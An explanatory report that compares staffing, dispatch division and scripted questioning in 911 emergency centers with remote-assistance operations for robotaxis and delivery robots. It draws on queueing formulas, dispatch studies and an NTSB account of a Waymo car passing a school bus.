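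Erlang C's assumption about handling times, that many calls are short and a few are very long, causes a smaller problem. Emergency calls roughly fit this pattern, since a duplicate report of a crash may take half a minute and a cardiac arrest much longer. If nearly all calls took the same time, waits would be shorter than the formula predicts.

The formula also doesn't account for busy signals, which turn callers away before they reach the queue. *Chapter I Standards*, from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), sets a separate limit of one busy signal per 100 call attempts. That limit applies to phone lines, so adding call-takers wouldn't satisfy it. The equivalent failure for a robot is a lost data connection, and a center that counts only the requests it receives would leave out the disconnected vehicles.

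### Utah's rule and the results elsewhere

The Utah Communications Authority's *911 Minimum Standards and Best Practices* (2019) once required every center to run a forecasting tool based on the Erlang C formula and to staff at the recommended level at all times. The inputs were a target of answering 95% of calls within 15 seconds, the center's own mean call time, and ten seconds of wrap-up work per call. Dispatchers didn't count toward the total, so a center couldn't meet the rule with people who were busy on the radio.

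The state had dropped this rule by January 2025. UCA's *911 Minimum Standards and Best Practices* (2025) requires at least two people answering 911 calls at all times, plus enough staff to meet NENA's two targets. Centers may rely on another center in the state for these staff. The new rule lets each center decide how to meet the targets, so none is held to a forecast that rests on doubtful assumptions. But a center learns it was short of staff only after callers have waited.

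The two-person minimum makes sense for a very small center. If four calls arrive in an hour and each takes 150 seconds, one person is busy only 17% of the time but answers 85% of calls within 15 seconds. Two people answer 99%, and each is busy about 8% of the time.

Utah measures compliance over a full year and excludes abandoned calls, in which the caller hangs up before anyone answers. This exclusion can change the result a lot. If 80 of 100 callers get an answer within 15 seconds, 5 get one later, and 15 hang up after half a minute, the center scores 80% with abandoned calls included and 94% without them.

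Results from individual centers vary widely:

| Center | Period | Calls answered in time |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles police | Three days in August 2025 | 44% to 65% within 15 s |
| Atlanta | 2025, part of the year | 83% within 15 s, 85% within 20 s |
| Cobb County, Georgia | 2025 | About 95% within 15 s |
| CONFIRE, California | 2025 | 92% within 10 s |

These centers don't all do the same job. CONFIRE receives calls that other 911 centers have already answered and transferred, so its total depends on what those centers pass on. Few agencies may know their own answering times. Chuck Berdan, a consultant and former 911 director who chairs an NFPA committee, told NFPA Journal that he could probably count on one hand the agencies he knew that tracked them.

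FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025) reports that Atlanta had cut its average wait from more than 24 seconds in 2023 to 10.52 seconds. A deputy director credited better staffing, call-routing software and public awareness of the city's non-emergency number. Yet 15% of callers waited more than 20 seconds. Only 2% waited between 15 and 20 seconds, so calls that missed the 15-second target usually missed the 20-second target too. If waits tail off as they do in the Erlang C queueing model, callers still waiting at 15 seconds waited another 38 seconds on average.

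The Los Angeles department calculated that it needed 100 operators over 24 hours to meet the 90% target. On the sampled days in August 2025, it had between 28 and 34 assigned to 911 calls, not counting secondary operators. On 4 August, it had ten more people than on the same date a year earlier and slightly fewer calls, and its service level rose from 45% to 65%. On 14 August, it had one more person than a year earlier and 6% more calls, and its service level fell from 47% to 44%. Adding staff helps most in a center this short-staffed, but three pairs of days can't show how much each extra person contributes.

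### Requests from robots

A remote assistance center can take both of the formula's inputs, arrival rate and handling time, from its request logs. Its requests often take less time to handle than emergency calls. At 30 seconds each, 1,660 requests an hour create the same load as the Los Angeles example, 13.8 erlangs, but meeting both NENA targets takes 17 agents instead of 20 call-takers. Agents with shorter tasks become free more often, so a waiting vehicle reaches one sooner.

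Like callers who hang up, many robots withdraw requests before an agent replies, as Waymo's cars do when they resolve the request themselves. Treating every request in Erlang C as needing a full answer would overstate the staff required, but leaving out the withdrawn ones would understate it, because an agent may already have opened the camera view and begun to work out the scene. The company would need to measure how much agent time the withdrawn requests use.

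Demand is harder to forecast for a robot fleet than for a city, because a software update can change overnight how often the whole fleet asks for help, while a city's emergency calls follow patterns that last for years. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car requests help every three hours on average, and each request takes 150 seconds to handle. This is about the Los Angeles load, so 20 agents can handle it. If an update makes the cars request help 20% more often, the share of requests that those 20 agents answer within 15 seconds falls from 95% to about 77%. If the update instead halves the requests, the center needs 12 agents rather than 10, because a smaller pool needs more spare capacity for its size.

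Rudin and colleagues advise centers to track updates to both the vehicle and the center's own software when interpreting performance data. For staffing, a cautious company could send each update to a small part of the fleet first, measure the new request rate and handling time, and rerun the formula before updating the rest. It would then use past logs mainly to see how requests vary by hour and place.

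The number of requests is essential for planning staffing but is a poor measure of safety. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a car that must cross a double yellow line to get around a blocked lane. One company may require an agent's permission each time, while another, after extensive testing, may let the car cross without it. Both cars may pass safely, but the first company's fleet sends far more requests and may be the safer of the two. A regulator that rewarded low request counts would encourage companies to remove checks.

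### Answered or moving again

NENA's standard measures the time until the conversation can begin, which is reasonable for a call-taker whose first job is to pick up. For a robotaxi blocking a lane, the wait for an agent may be a small part of the delay. Suppose a car stops behind a delivery van and its software takes 20 seconds to request help. An agent answers 5 seconds later and takes 30 seconds to choose a path, and the car takes 5 seconds to move off. The car has blocked the lane for a minute, but an answering-time standard covers only the 5 seconds it waited for an agent.

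Rudin and colleagues propose measuring stopped vehicle response time instead, which is the time from an unplanned stop in the roadway until the vehicle moves again or a crew recovers it. Stops for passengers, traffic lights and congestion don't count. Rudin and colleagues prefer the full distribution of these times to a fixed cutoff, though they mention counting stops longer than two minutes as an alternative.

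The stopped-vehicle measure includes cars that stop without asking for help, which never enter the queue and so can't lower its service level. It also includes the time a car stays stopped after an agent responds. If an agent opens a request within seconds but can't solve the problem, and a tow truck takes 20 minutes to arrive, the request meets the answering-time standard even though the recorded stop is longer than 20 minutes.

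The total time a car is stopped can't replace the answering time for setting staffing, because the delay may come from the software, the agent, the road or the tow truck, and extra agents shorten only some of these delays. A center needs the answering time to set staffing and the total stop time to see whether the service works. It also needs to check the quality of the answers, because an agent under pressure to get cars moving may approve a path too quickly. The 911 representatives in the NFPA study had the same worry, and told researchers that accuracy mattered more than the time limits.

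Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" is not a service level, because it specifies neither a time limit nor the share of requests that must meet it. Private contracts may contain more exact targets. Rudin and colleagues found that some companies use contractors for much of their operations staff and can define requirements in service-level agreements. A city whose streets the cars block isn't a party to those agreements. To compare companies, the city would need each one to state its time limit, the share of requests answered within that limit, how it counts requests that the car withdraws, and how long its vehicles stay stopped.

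## Separating call-taking from dispatch, and the limit of one radio channel

After a call-taker answers, the center still has to send a crew and stay in radio contact with it. According to Transform911's *Transforming 911 Report*, call-takers in small centers may have to do this too because staff are short. Radio work also changes how a center calculates its staffing, because any free call-taker can answer the next 911 call, but each radio channel needs a particular person who is listening to it and knows which crews are out.

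### One emergency in two centers

Suppose a man calls because his wife has collapsed at home. This example uses invented times to show where the two arrangements differ.

| After the answer | One person does both jobs | Call-taker and dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| 25 s | Has the address | Call-taker enters the address |
| 40 s | Hears that she isn't breathing, asks the caller to hold | Call-taker enters this and starts explaining chest compressions |
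| 45 s | Sends an ambulance by radio | Dispatcher reads the entry and picks an ambulance |
| 55 s | Returns to the caller and starts explaining compressions | Dispatcher sends the ambulance |
| 90 s | Breaks off because the crew asks for the apartment number | Dispatcher answers the crew while the call-taker keeps counting compressions |

The one-person center sends the ambulance ten seconds sooner because nobody has to type the details for a colleague and wait for the colleague to read them. But the husband gets his first instructions 15 seconds later, and they stop each time the dispatcher has to answer the radio. If a second 911 call comes in, that caller waits too.

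Splitting the two jobs adds a chance of error at the handover. If a call-taker hears "Oak Court" but types "Oak Street", the dispatcher, who never heard the caller, sends the crew to the wrong place. Someone doing both jobs can mishear an address, but is still on the line with the caller when the crew can't find the house.

In a draft evaluation of its own procedures, CONFIRE (2021) describes two ways to shorten the handover. For complaints such as chest pain or an unconscious patient, staff send a crew at once and ask the usual medical questions afterwards. For certain types of call, software notifies the crew automatically, which also reduces the dispatcher's workload.

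Some centers train everyone for both jobs. In 1997, emergency communications officers in Chesterfield County, Virginia, answered 911 calls, entered them and dispatched the crews, according to FireRescue1. A supervisor can move cross-trained staff between the phones and the radio as the load shifts. Cross-training didn't solve Chesterfield's larger problem of understaffing, with only 42 of the center's 64 positions filled.

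### When the two can talk

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Greater Manchester Police in England, although both arrangements compared use two people. Microeconomic Insights' *Face-to-Face Communication in Organizations* describes how a handler answers the emergency call and enters a description of the incident in a computer system, and a radio operator reads it and assigns an officer. Sometimes, for reasons outside their control, the two could also talk in person.

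Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2018), in *Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations*, found that productivity was higher when call-takers and radio operators could talk face to face. The effect was stronger for urgent and complex incidents and when the workers were under pressure. The call-taker's typed entry evidently leaves out things the radio operator needs, and a short conversation can supply some of them.

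The conversation takes up the handler's time, though. In a later version, Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2020) model this as a trade-off between helping a colleague and doing one's own work. A handler who is explaining an entry isn't answering the next call, so a manager who looked only at answering times would see the help as a delay.

Fele (2008), in *The Collaborative Production of Responses and Dispatching on the Radio*, used video from an Italian medical emergency center to study how colleagues around the call-taker help make sense of a call. Audio tapes don't capture this help, so a center that relied on them when deciding to move its dispatchers to another building could lose help it didn't know it had.

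Whether a small center should split call-taking from dispatch depends more on how often a second call or a radio message interrupts the first call than on the evidence above. A center can count these interruptions.

### Why a quiet channel still needs a dispatcher

APCO's *RETAINS FAQs*, which accompany the association's staffing toolkit, define a coverage position as a console that a center staffs around the clock, regardless of how busy it is. Dispatcher and shift supervisor positions are typical examples. A center that fills three dispatcher positions all day and a fourth for one 12-hour shift has 3.5 coverage positions, or 84 hours to staff each day.

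The number of radio channels determines the number of dispatchers. In APCO's example, a center with four channels needs four dispatchers at all times, plus people to relieve them. The number of channels in turn depends on how many officers the department thinks one dispatcher can safely look after.

Erlang C, the formula for call-takers, gives a much lower number of dispatchers. If each of the four channels carries 18 exchanges an hour and each exchange takes a dispatcher 30 seconds, the total load is 0.6 erlangs. Two people sharing all the channels would answer 93% of radio calls within 15 seconds. Four dispatchers would each be busy only 15% of the time.

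The two extra people cover work that the formula leaves out. A police officer calling for help must not be among the 7% who wait. The dispatcher also has to notice when an officer has gone quiet, which the formula doesn't include because there is no call. A dispatcher listening to two channels may hear two crews speak at once, and a simple radio can't put one of them on hold as a phone system can.

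Call-takers are usually much busier. APCO considers it desirable for agents to spend 80% to 90% of the hour processing calls. In the Los Angeles example, a staff that busy would miss NENA's answering-time target, though a center with three times as many calls could meet both goals.

The division between phone and radio can also affect funding. When a center asks the North Carolina 911 Board to pay for more workstations, the board considers only call-taking duties. A small center where one person both answers calls and works the radio can't use the radio work to justify another workstation.

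### How full a channel can get

Take a channel that serves 20 crews and carries 300 transmissions an hour, each lasting four seconds on average. There are several ways to express its load:

| Measure | In the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Units per channel | 20 crews | How much each crew talks |
| Transmissions an hour | 300 | How long they last and how much work they cause |
| Airtime share | 300 × 4 ÷ 3,600 = 33% | Typing, phone calls and planning between transmissions |
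| Incidents dispatched an hour | 12, say | The difference between a parking complaint and a building fire |

For centers where each employee handles both phone and radio, APCO considers the number of incidents dispatched a more realistic measure of workload than the number of times someone presses the talk button. Most software records only what APCO calls busy time, the time a person spends talking, so a dispatcher with 33% airtime may have no free time.

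APCO leaves the safe number of officers per dispatcher to each department, so one city's limit isn't a standard for another. A channel becomes unreliable long before its airtime runs out, because the chances for a clash grow faster than traffic. Crews listen before they speak, so clashes tend to happen when a transmission ends and two people who were waiting press their buttons together. If people want to speak at random moments, two or more will start waiting during about 4% of the transmissions in the example, or 13 times an hour. Doubling the traffic to 600 transmissions an hour raises this to 14%, or about 87 times an hour, which is more than six times as many chances for a clash. The estimate is rough, since crews normally let others finish an exchange, but those who hold back add to the number waiting.

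When two people transmit at once on an ordinary analog channel, listeners may hear only the stronger signal, or just noise. Neither speaker knows, because the radio can't receive while it is sending. A crew can believe it has reported a danger when nobody heard the report. Having the receiver read each message back catches the failure but adds another transmission to a crowded channel. At LaGuardia, the fire convoy waited 34 seconds before repeating a call that another transmission had blocked.

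The matching measure for controllers is frequency occupancy, the share of time that someone is talking on the frequency. If the 29 transmissions in the last two minutes before the Washington collision averaged three seconds each, speech filled 73% of that time. Because the controller was working two frequencies, each could seem fairly quiet to its pilots while he had little time to think. A center therefore has to add up airtime for each person as well as for each channel.

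### A turnpike center takes on automated vehicles

Cummings and her team at Duke studied a different way to divide work, between ordinary dispatching and automated vehicles. They modeled their regional center on the North Carolina Turnpike Authority's operations, not on a 911 center. The Authority's dispatchers watch road cameras, manage incidents, post messages on overhead signs and write reports.

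The team listed 13 existing tasks, with how often each one comes up, how long it takes and how long it can wait. The simulation played out an eight-hour shift 2,000 times. Working dispatchers then reviewed the model, and the team changed it until they felt that it reflected their job. Only then did the team add three new tasks:

- Checking on platoons, in which automated trucks follow one with a human driver, takes five minutes and comes up every 20 minutes.
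- Remote control of a state-owned vehicle takes 20 minutes and comes up every 100 minutes.
- Talking to passengers takes one to five minutes and also comes up every 100 minutes.

Nobody had published data on such tasks, so these times are the team's estimates. In one version, the team tripled the new work, because earlier simulations had suggested that overcautious automated cars could cause about three times as many traffic conflicts. The table gives the average utilization:

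| Staffing | Normal shift | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One dispatcher, existing tasks | 76% | 76% |
| One dispatcher, new tasks added | 82% | 84% |
| One dispatcher, new tasks tripled | 93% | 97% |
| Two dispatchers sharing everything | 54% each | 56% each |
| Two sharing, new tasks tripled | 71% each | 82% each |
| One regular dispatcher and one for automated vehicles | 76% and 15% | 76% and 20% |

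Cummings considers the risk of human error higher when utilization exceeds 70%, and her full report adds that people become bored and distracted below 30%. By these thresholds, the existing job is already too much for one person, and a specialist in automated vehicles would have too little to do. Two people who share the work spend more total time on it than one person does, which Cummings attributes to the time they need to agree on who does what.

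The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Multiplying each task's length by its frequency gives different totals. Platoon checks alone would take 25% of a shift and the three new tasks together 48%, but the simulated specialist, who does just those three tasks, is busy for only 15%. The existing tasks add up to about 106% of one person's time instead of 76%. Some tasks may drop out of the simulation after waiting too long, but this can hardly explain the gap, because the specialist is free most of the day.

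With the published task times, sharing would still be better, at a workload of 77% each before any time for coordination, but for a different reason. Without it, the specialist would have a reasonable workload of 48%, while the regular dispatcher would have more work than time. A company that copied the method should check this calculation before relying on the simulation. It would also need its own data on mistakes, because the team had no error rates for road dispatchers and left errors out of the model.

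### How robot companies divide the work

A 911 center splits the work on each emergency into stages, while robotaxi companies tend to split work by who needs help. Rudin and colleagues describe an arrangement in which remote assistants help the vehicle, rider support talks to the passengers, and incident response deals with collisions and other disruptions. Waymo certifies the members of its Event Response Team to handle collisions and bases the whole team in the United States.

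Other designs combine the jobs. The National Academies describe remote operators for automated transit who would handle several vehicles, take video calls from passengers and check the cabins for problems. These operators would probably sit with the dispatchers so that they could talk during an emergency. Like the one-person 911 center, this design avoids a handover but lets a passenger's question interrupt work on a stopped vehicle.

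When roles are separate, a single collision can reach three people at once. The car sends a remote assistant a request to continue, the passenger presses the help button, and a police officer phones the company. The assistant might approve a path around the wreck while a colleague promises the officer that the car will stay where it is, so one person needs the final say over whether the car moves.

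Rudin and colleagues recommend a triage team that receives reports from every source and sends each to the right people. They also suggest sharing dashboards and seating rider support near the remote assistants. The Manchester results support the seating advice, especially for urgent and complex cases.

Event response is a coverage position, because somebody has to be ready even on a day without collisions. In a fleet with two serious collisions a day that take 40 minutes each, one responder would be busy less than 6% of the time. But about once every nine days, a collision would happen while the responder was still handling another. With two responders, a collision would happen while both were busy only about once a year. Responders could handle routine requests between collisions, as long as they can drop those requests immediately.

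### Data links and voice loops

Robots don't have to take turns on a radio channel. Each vehicle sends its request over its own data connection, and software can queue requests that arrive together. The vehicles still share the cellular network, and Rudin and colleagues warn that a large crowd can make it unreliable. They suggest using more than one carrier and having a vehicle with a weak signal send only basic data, such as its position.

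Passengers, police officers and firefighters need to talk to someone, and an agent can still hold only one conversation at a time. A firefighter who wants a car moved off a hose can't wait behind a passenger asking about a fare. A center could use Erlang C to staff rider support, but it needs to keep someone available for emergency crews however few calls they make.

Several people inside the center may also need to follow the same event. Rudin and colleagues suggest voice loops, audio channels that staff in different places can listen to together. In space shuttle mission control, every controller could hear the flight director's loop, but only the director and the front-room controllers could speak on it. The front room used another loop to talk to its support staff, and conference loops were for failures.

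For automated vehicles, they give the example of a remote assistant who monitors three vehicles and listens to at least three channels, one for each. They offer this arrangement as a fallback for when staff can't move to a backup site, and don't present three as a tested limit. They also propose a channel for the whole center and one for each team, which would give the assistant five. If each channel is active 15% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the three vehicle channels will be active at once about 6% of the time. With all five channels, the figure is about 16%. The overlap would be worse in a real emergency because everyone would be talking about the same thing.

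The example assumes assignment-based supervision. An agent who serves a queue could instead join a vehicle's channel when a case opens and leave when it closes. It would make more sense to limit that agent's open voice channels than the number of vehicles, since each open channel can interrupt the agent at any moment.

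## Scripted questions for emergency callers and for robots asking for help

A call-taker has to find out what is wrong before choosing what help to send, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Many ambulance services therefore have call-takers read their questions from a script. Robot companies also write questions in advance, but the vehicle asks them and a person in the operations center answers. In January 2026, a remote agent wrongly answered a robotaxi's question about a school bus, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

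### One call under the Medical Priority Dispatch System

Jeff Clawson, a Utah physician, devised the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) in the late 1970s as a set of cards. The first computer version dates to 1986, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The software leads the call-taker through yes-or-no questions. It sorts each call under one of 33 chief complaints, according to EMRA, an association of emergency medicine residents. The answers also set a priority level, which Azizi Search's *Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System* describes as running from A (minor) to E (immediately life-threatening).

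The man whose wife has collapsed at home would go through these steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Address | The call-taker asks where the emergency is and checks the address |
| Open question | Asked what happened, the husband says she fell down in the kitchen |
| Key questions | Is she conscious? No. Is she breathing? No. |
| Chief complaint | Cardiac arrest |
| Priority code | Level E |
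| Response | The center sends the nearest suitable crew with lights and sirens |
| Instructions | The call-taker reads out how to do chest compressions |

*Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of an English ambulance service, lists these opening questions from version 12.1 of the system. Two "no" answers are enough for a cardiac arrest code. For chest pain or a fall, the call-taker would ask more key questions before the software set the priority. Call-takers can still use some judgment by overriding the recommended code. In *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability*, Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007) set out to check this practice against paramedics' findings.

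The main alternative is criteria-based dispatch. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest protocol comparison* describes it as a set of guidelines and prompts for dispatchers with clinical experience. Copenhagen, Stockholm and Oslo use local versions of one Norwegian guide, which tells dispatchers to confirm that the patient is unconscious and then turn to the page for "unconscious patient, not breathing normally". Each dispatcher decides how to check the patient's breathing, so some ask whether the patient is breathing and others ask whether the breathing is normal.

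The extra word matters because many people gasp for a while after their heart has stopped. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reports that this gasping, called agonal breathing, occurs in 30% to 60% of cardiac arrests. Callers may describe it as snoring or weak breathing, and a husband who hears it can truthfully answer that his wife is breathing.

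*Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* compared the three cities:

| City | Calls in which the dispatcher addressed abnormal breathing | Cardiac arrests recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 98% | 96% |
| Stockholm | 7% | 83% |
| Copenhagen | 34% | 71% |

Dispatchers in Oslo asked the question almost every time and had the best result. But dispatchers in Stockholm asked it much less often than those in Copenhagen and still did better, so asking the question can't be the whole explanation. A script can make everyone ask the same thing, but it won't help if the wording is wrong. For example, the opening questions in version 12.1 ask only whether the patient is breathing.

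### How often call-takers recognize a cardiac arrest

*Diagnosis of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Drennan, Geri and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 47 studies of how well call-takers recognize cardiac arrest. The median sensitivity, which is the share of real cardiac arrests that call-takers recognize, was 79%. The median specificity, which is the share of other calls that they correctly rule out, was 99%. If 10,000 calls include 100 cardiac arrests, a center with those results recognizes 79 and misses 21. It also mistakes 99 of the other 9,900 calls for cardiac arrests, so more than half of the 178 calls it treats as cardiac arrests are false alarms.

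Sensitivity varied widely around the median, from 46% to 98%, and Drennan and colleagues rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. They saw no obvious difference between scripts and guidelines, or between dispatchers with and without medical training. Specificity was much lower in studies that included only unconscious patients, who are the hard cases.

One study compared the two approaches directly. *Comparison of Medical Priority Dispatch (MPD) and Criteria Based Dispatch (CBD)* (2014) covered a year of confirmed cardiac arrests in Richmond, Virginia, which used the script, and Oslo, which used guidelines:

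| | Richmond (100 calls) | Oslo (140 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 82% | 77% |
| Callers offered compression instructions | 81% | 74% |
| Median time to sending an ambulance | 15 s | 33 s |
| Median time to first compression | 4.3 min | 3.7 min |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance. The abstract's conclusion that Oslo offered instructions more often contradicts the figures reported there. The cities also differ in staff, callers and ambulances, so the script may not explain even the clear difference in sending times. Oslo's recognition rate was 77% in this study and 96% in the Scandinavian one, although the center used guidelines in both. The studies may have selected calls differently, but when results for one city vary by 19 points, a difference of a few points between the systems is weak evidence that either is better.

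Most other evidence for scripts comes from comparisons over time. *Telephone-assisted CPR*, a literature review, cites a London study in which the number of correctly identified cardiac arrests tripled after the city adopted MPDS. But a center that buys a script may also retrain its staff and start checking recordings, and any of these changes could raise the number. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found 26 studies of protocols and quality improvement, but no randomized trial comparing one type of protocol with another.

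The evidence for training is somewhat stronger. In a randomized trial that Drennan and colleagues describe, 157 dispatchers either practiced on simulated calls or got no extra training. On the harder calls, the trained group recognized the need for compressions 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the others. A center that buys a script without training people to use it may lose much of the benefit.

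Software that listens to the call has been less successful than its accuracy suggested. In one comparison, a machine-learning program detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests, against 72.5% for dispatchers, but its specificity was lower, at 97.3% against 98.8%. In the example of 10,000 calls, the program would find about 12 more cardiac arrests than dispatchers and raise about 150 more false alarms. In a randomized trial, call-takers who received alerts from such software recognized no more cardiac arrests than those who didn't.

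### Missed emergencies and unnecessary responses

A center can miss fewer serious cases by treating more calls as serious, but will send more crews to people who don't need them. Overtriage means sending a higher-priority response than the patient needs. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* shows the trade-off in a Swedish simulation. Fifty-three call-takers each handled 26 calls from actors, half with the existing guide, which has three priority levels, and half with a prototype that has four.

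| | Existing guide | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priority | 54% | 48% |
| Sensitivity for the highest priority | 83% | 54% |
| Overtriage | 38% | 29% |

The prototype sent fewer crews too urgently but missed nearly half of the most urgent cases. The comparison puts the prototype at a slight disadvantage, because a scale with four levels allows more kinds of error. For cardiac arrest, Drennan and colleagues argue that the life-threatening harm of a missed case probably outweighs the small risks of overdiagnosis, such as a broken rib from unnecessary chest compressions, so they expect emergency services to prefer high sensitivity.

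Few studies report both overtriage and undertriage. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, found that only two of its 18 articles reported both, along with every measure of accuracy. A company leaves the same gap if it publishes how often its agents answer quickly but not how often they treat a request as too urgent or not urgent enough.

### Delay in obvious cases

Critics object that a script wastes time when the emergency is obvious. They say a caller who shouts that a man has no pulse shouldn't have to answer a list of questions first.

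The center can avoid much of this delay by sending a crew first and asking questions afterwards, as CONFIRE does for an unconscious patient. Richmond sent an ambulance in 15 seconds using a script. Weiser, van Tulder and colleagues (2013) tested a similar idea in a randomized trial, *Dispatchers impression plus Medical Priority Dispatch System reduced dispatch centre times*, and found that combining the dispatcher's own impression with the script shortened the time at the dispatch center. In *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*, ambulances were on their way after a median of 88 seconds, while dispatchers took a median of 113 seconds to recognize the cardiac arrest.

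The objection is stronger for the instructions. Swedish callers took a median of 240 seconds to begin chest compressions under a dispatcher's direction. The American Heart Association's minimum standard is for dispatchers to recognize cardiac arrest within 90 seconds, but they did so in only 35% of recognizable cases. The first compression came later in Richmond than in Oslo, even though the ambulance left sooner.

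Shortening the instructions helps. *Time delays and capability of elderly to activate speaker function* cites an experiment in which dispatchers needed 165 seconds to explain compressions with rescue breaths and 79 seconds to explain compressions alone. But it also cites 519 MPDS calls, made after the service had removed the breathing and pulse steps, in which the first compression still took four minutes on average.

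Instructions get more callers to act. ILCOR (2024), the international committee on resuscitation, summarizes a study of the ALERT instruction protocol in which the share of patients who received compressions from a bystander rose from 9.9% to 22.5%. The median time to the first compression fell from 253 to 168 seconds, and slightly more patients reached the hospital with a heartbeat, but neither change was statistically significant. The most common reason for not using the protocol was that the dispatcher hadn't offered help.

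### A robotaxi's question about a school bus

Emergency dispatchers question callers, but when a robot asks for help, its software asks the question and a person answers. The software asks the same way every time, so it needs no script to be consistent, but the person can overlook something or misread the question.

The three types of interaction that Rudin and colleagues describe leave room for different mistakes. In the case of a possible school bus, they would look like this:

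| Type | Exchange | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The car suggests that the vehicle ahead is a school bus, and the agent confirms or rejects this | The agent accepts a wrong suggestion or misreads the question |
| Input | The car asks what is ahead, and the agent identifies it | The agent overlooks something that the car hadn't pointed out |
| Request | The agent tells the car to stop and wait | Nobody notices that the car needs to stop |

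The best public record of such an exchange is the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Three cars passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

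In January the car correctly stopped and asked for help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo had updated its software in November. It recalled the software in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the software fault could let a car slow or stop for a bus and then continue.

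The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No". The question may have confused the agent because it combines two facts. An agent who saw a school bus but missed its lights would answer "No", and so would one who thought it was a different kind of bus. Other cars driving past may also have made it look as if the bus wasn't signaling. Separate questions about the type of bus, the lights and the stop arms would at least show which fact the agent got wrong.

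A wrong "No" is also much worse than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" keeps an empty car waiting for a minute or so. Cardiac arrest calls have the same imbalance, and it justifies the same preference for caution here. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus, but that would take more staff time, and two agents looking at the same poor picture might make the same mistake.

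### A script for a stopped delivery robot

Most fields of an emergency script have a counterpart for robots. This invented example is for a delivery robot that has stopped on a sidewalk or at a crossing:

| Field | For the robot | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Position, and whether the map shows a sidewalk, crosswalk, road or railroad track | Robot |
| What happened | Live view and the last ten seconds of video | Robot |
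| Chief complaint | Blocked, stuck, tipped over, hit someone, tampering, lost, or unknown | Agent |
| First key question | Is a person touching the robot or in its path? Yes, no or can't tell | Agent |
| Second key question | Is the robot blocking anyone's way? Yes, no or can't tell | Agent |
| Priority | E for an injury or a railroad track, down to A for a robot that is in nobody's way | Software, from the answers |
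| Response | New path, field crew or emergency services | Agent |
| Instructions | A spoken message asking people nearby to stand back | Agent |
| Confirmation | Whether the robot accepted the command and what it is about to do | Robot |

Suppose the robot stops on a curb ramp and its software classifies the cause as a blocked path. The agent watches the video, sees a wheel caught in a grate, and picks "stuck". Nobody is touching the robot, but a man in a wheelchair can't get past, so the software raises the priority. The agent tries backing the robot up a short distance while a field crew sets off.

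The script treats "can't tell" as a "yes", so the robot doesn't move if the agent is unsure whether someone is in its path. A railroad track needs its own rule because staying there is dangerous too. Being on the track is enough to give a robot priority E, and the agent contacts the railroad before answering anything else.

The agent sees the video before the robot's explanation because a wrong explanation can mislead. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that recognition took longer when callers named a condition instead of describing symptoms, particularly if they named the wrong one. For example, a caller may report a seizure when the patient's heart has stopped. The emergency script begins with an open question for the same reason. However, the robot's guess will often be right, and hiding it at first delays the agent by a few seconds, so a company would have to test whether avoiding wrong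 guesses is worth the delay.

Rudin and colleagues recommend a display that shows the problem clearly in one window and suggests the procedure to follow, as aircraft displays show a checklist with a fault message. They also want the operator to have no doubt about whether the vehicle is ready for guidance, acting on it, or unable to act on it. An emergency call-taker gets this feedback by listening to the caller count chest compressions.

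### Frightened callers and overconfident robots

A caller usually knows that something is badly wrong, even if they can't explain it. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists the caller's emotional state among the known obstacles to recognition. But in a Taiwanese study cited by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, only 8.4% of callers were at the two highest levels of the scale used, where they were crying, yelling or otherwise unable to cooperate. Those who calmed down began compressions quickly.

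Unlike a panicked caller, a robot can send its exact position and speed, but it may not detect that anything is wrong. Koopman (2025) argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car fails to detect that it should ask for help. Cars from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete. If the software mistakes wet concrete for road, nothing triggers a request for help, and no script for the agent can make up for the missing request.

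Rudin and colleagues suggest giving the vehicle several independent ways to raise an alert and having staff check on each vehicle from time to time. These checks would catch slow problems, such as a car that has been stuck for ten minutes without asking for help, but would rarely catch a sudden mistake. If staff looked at each of 3,000 cars for ten seconds every hour, the work would keep more than eight people constantly busy, yet a ten-second mistake would have only about a 1 in 180 chance of overlapping with a check. Rudin and colleagues also propose using a record of past incidents to prompt closer watching where trouble is common.

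When a vehicle requests help, the agent may need more time than the exchange allows. Koopman estimates that a person joining a chaotic scene might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it, and longer if the video is poor. Waymo's agents typically take a few seconds, which may be enough for a double-parked van but not for a school bus.

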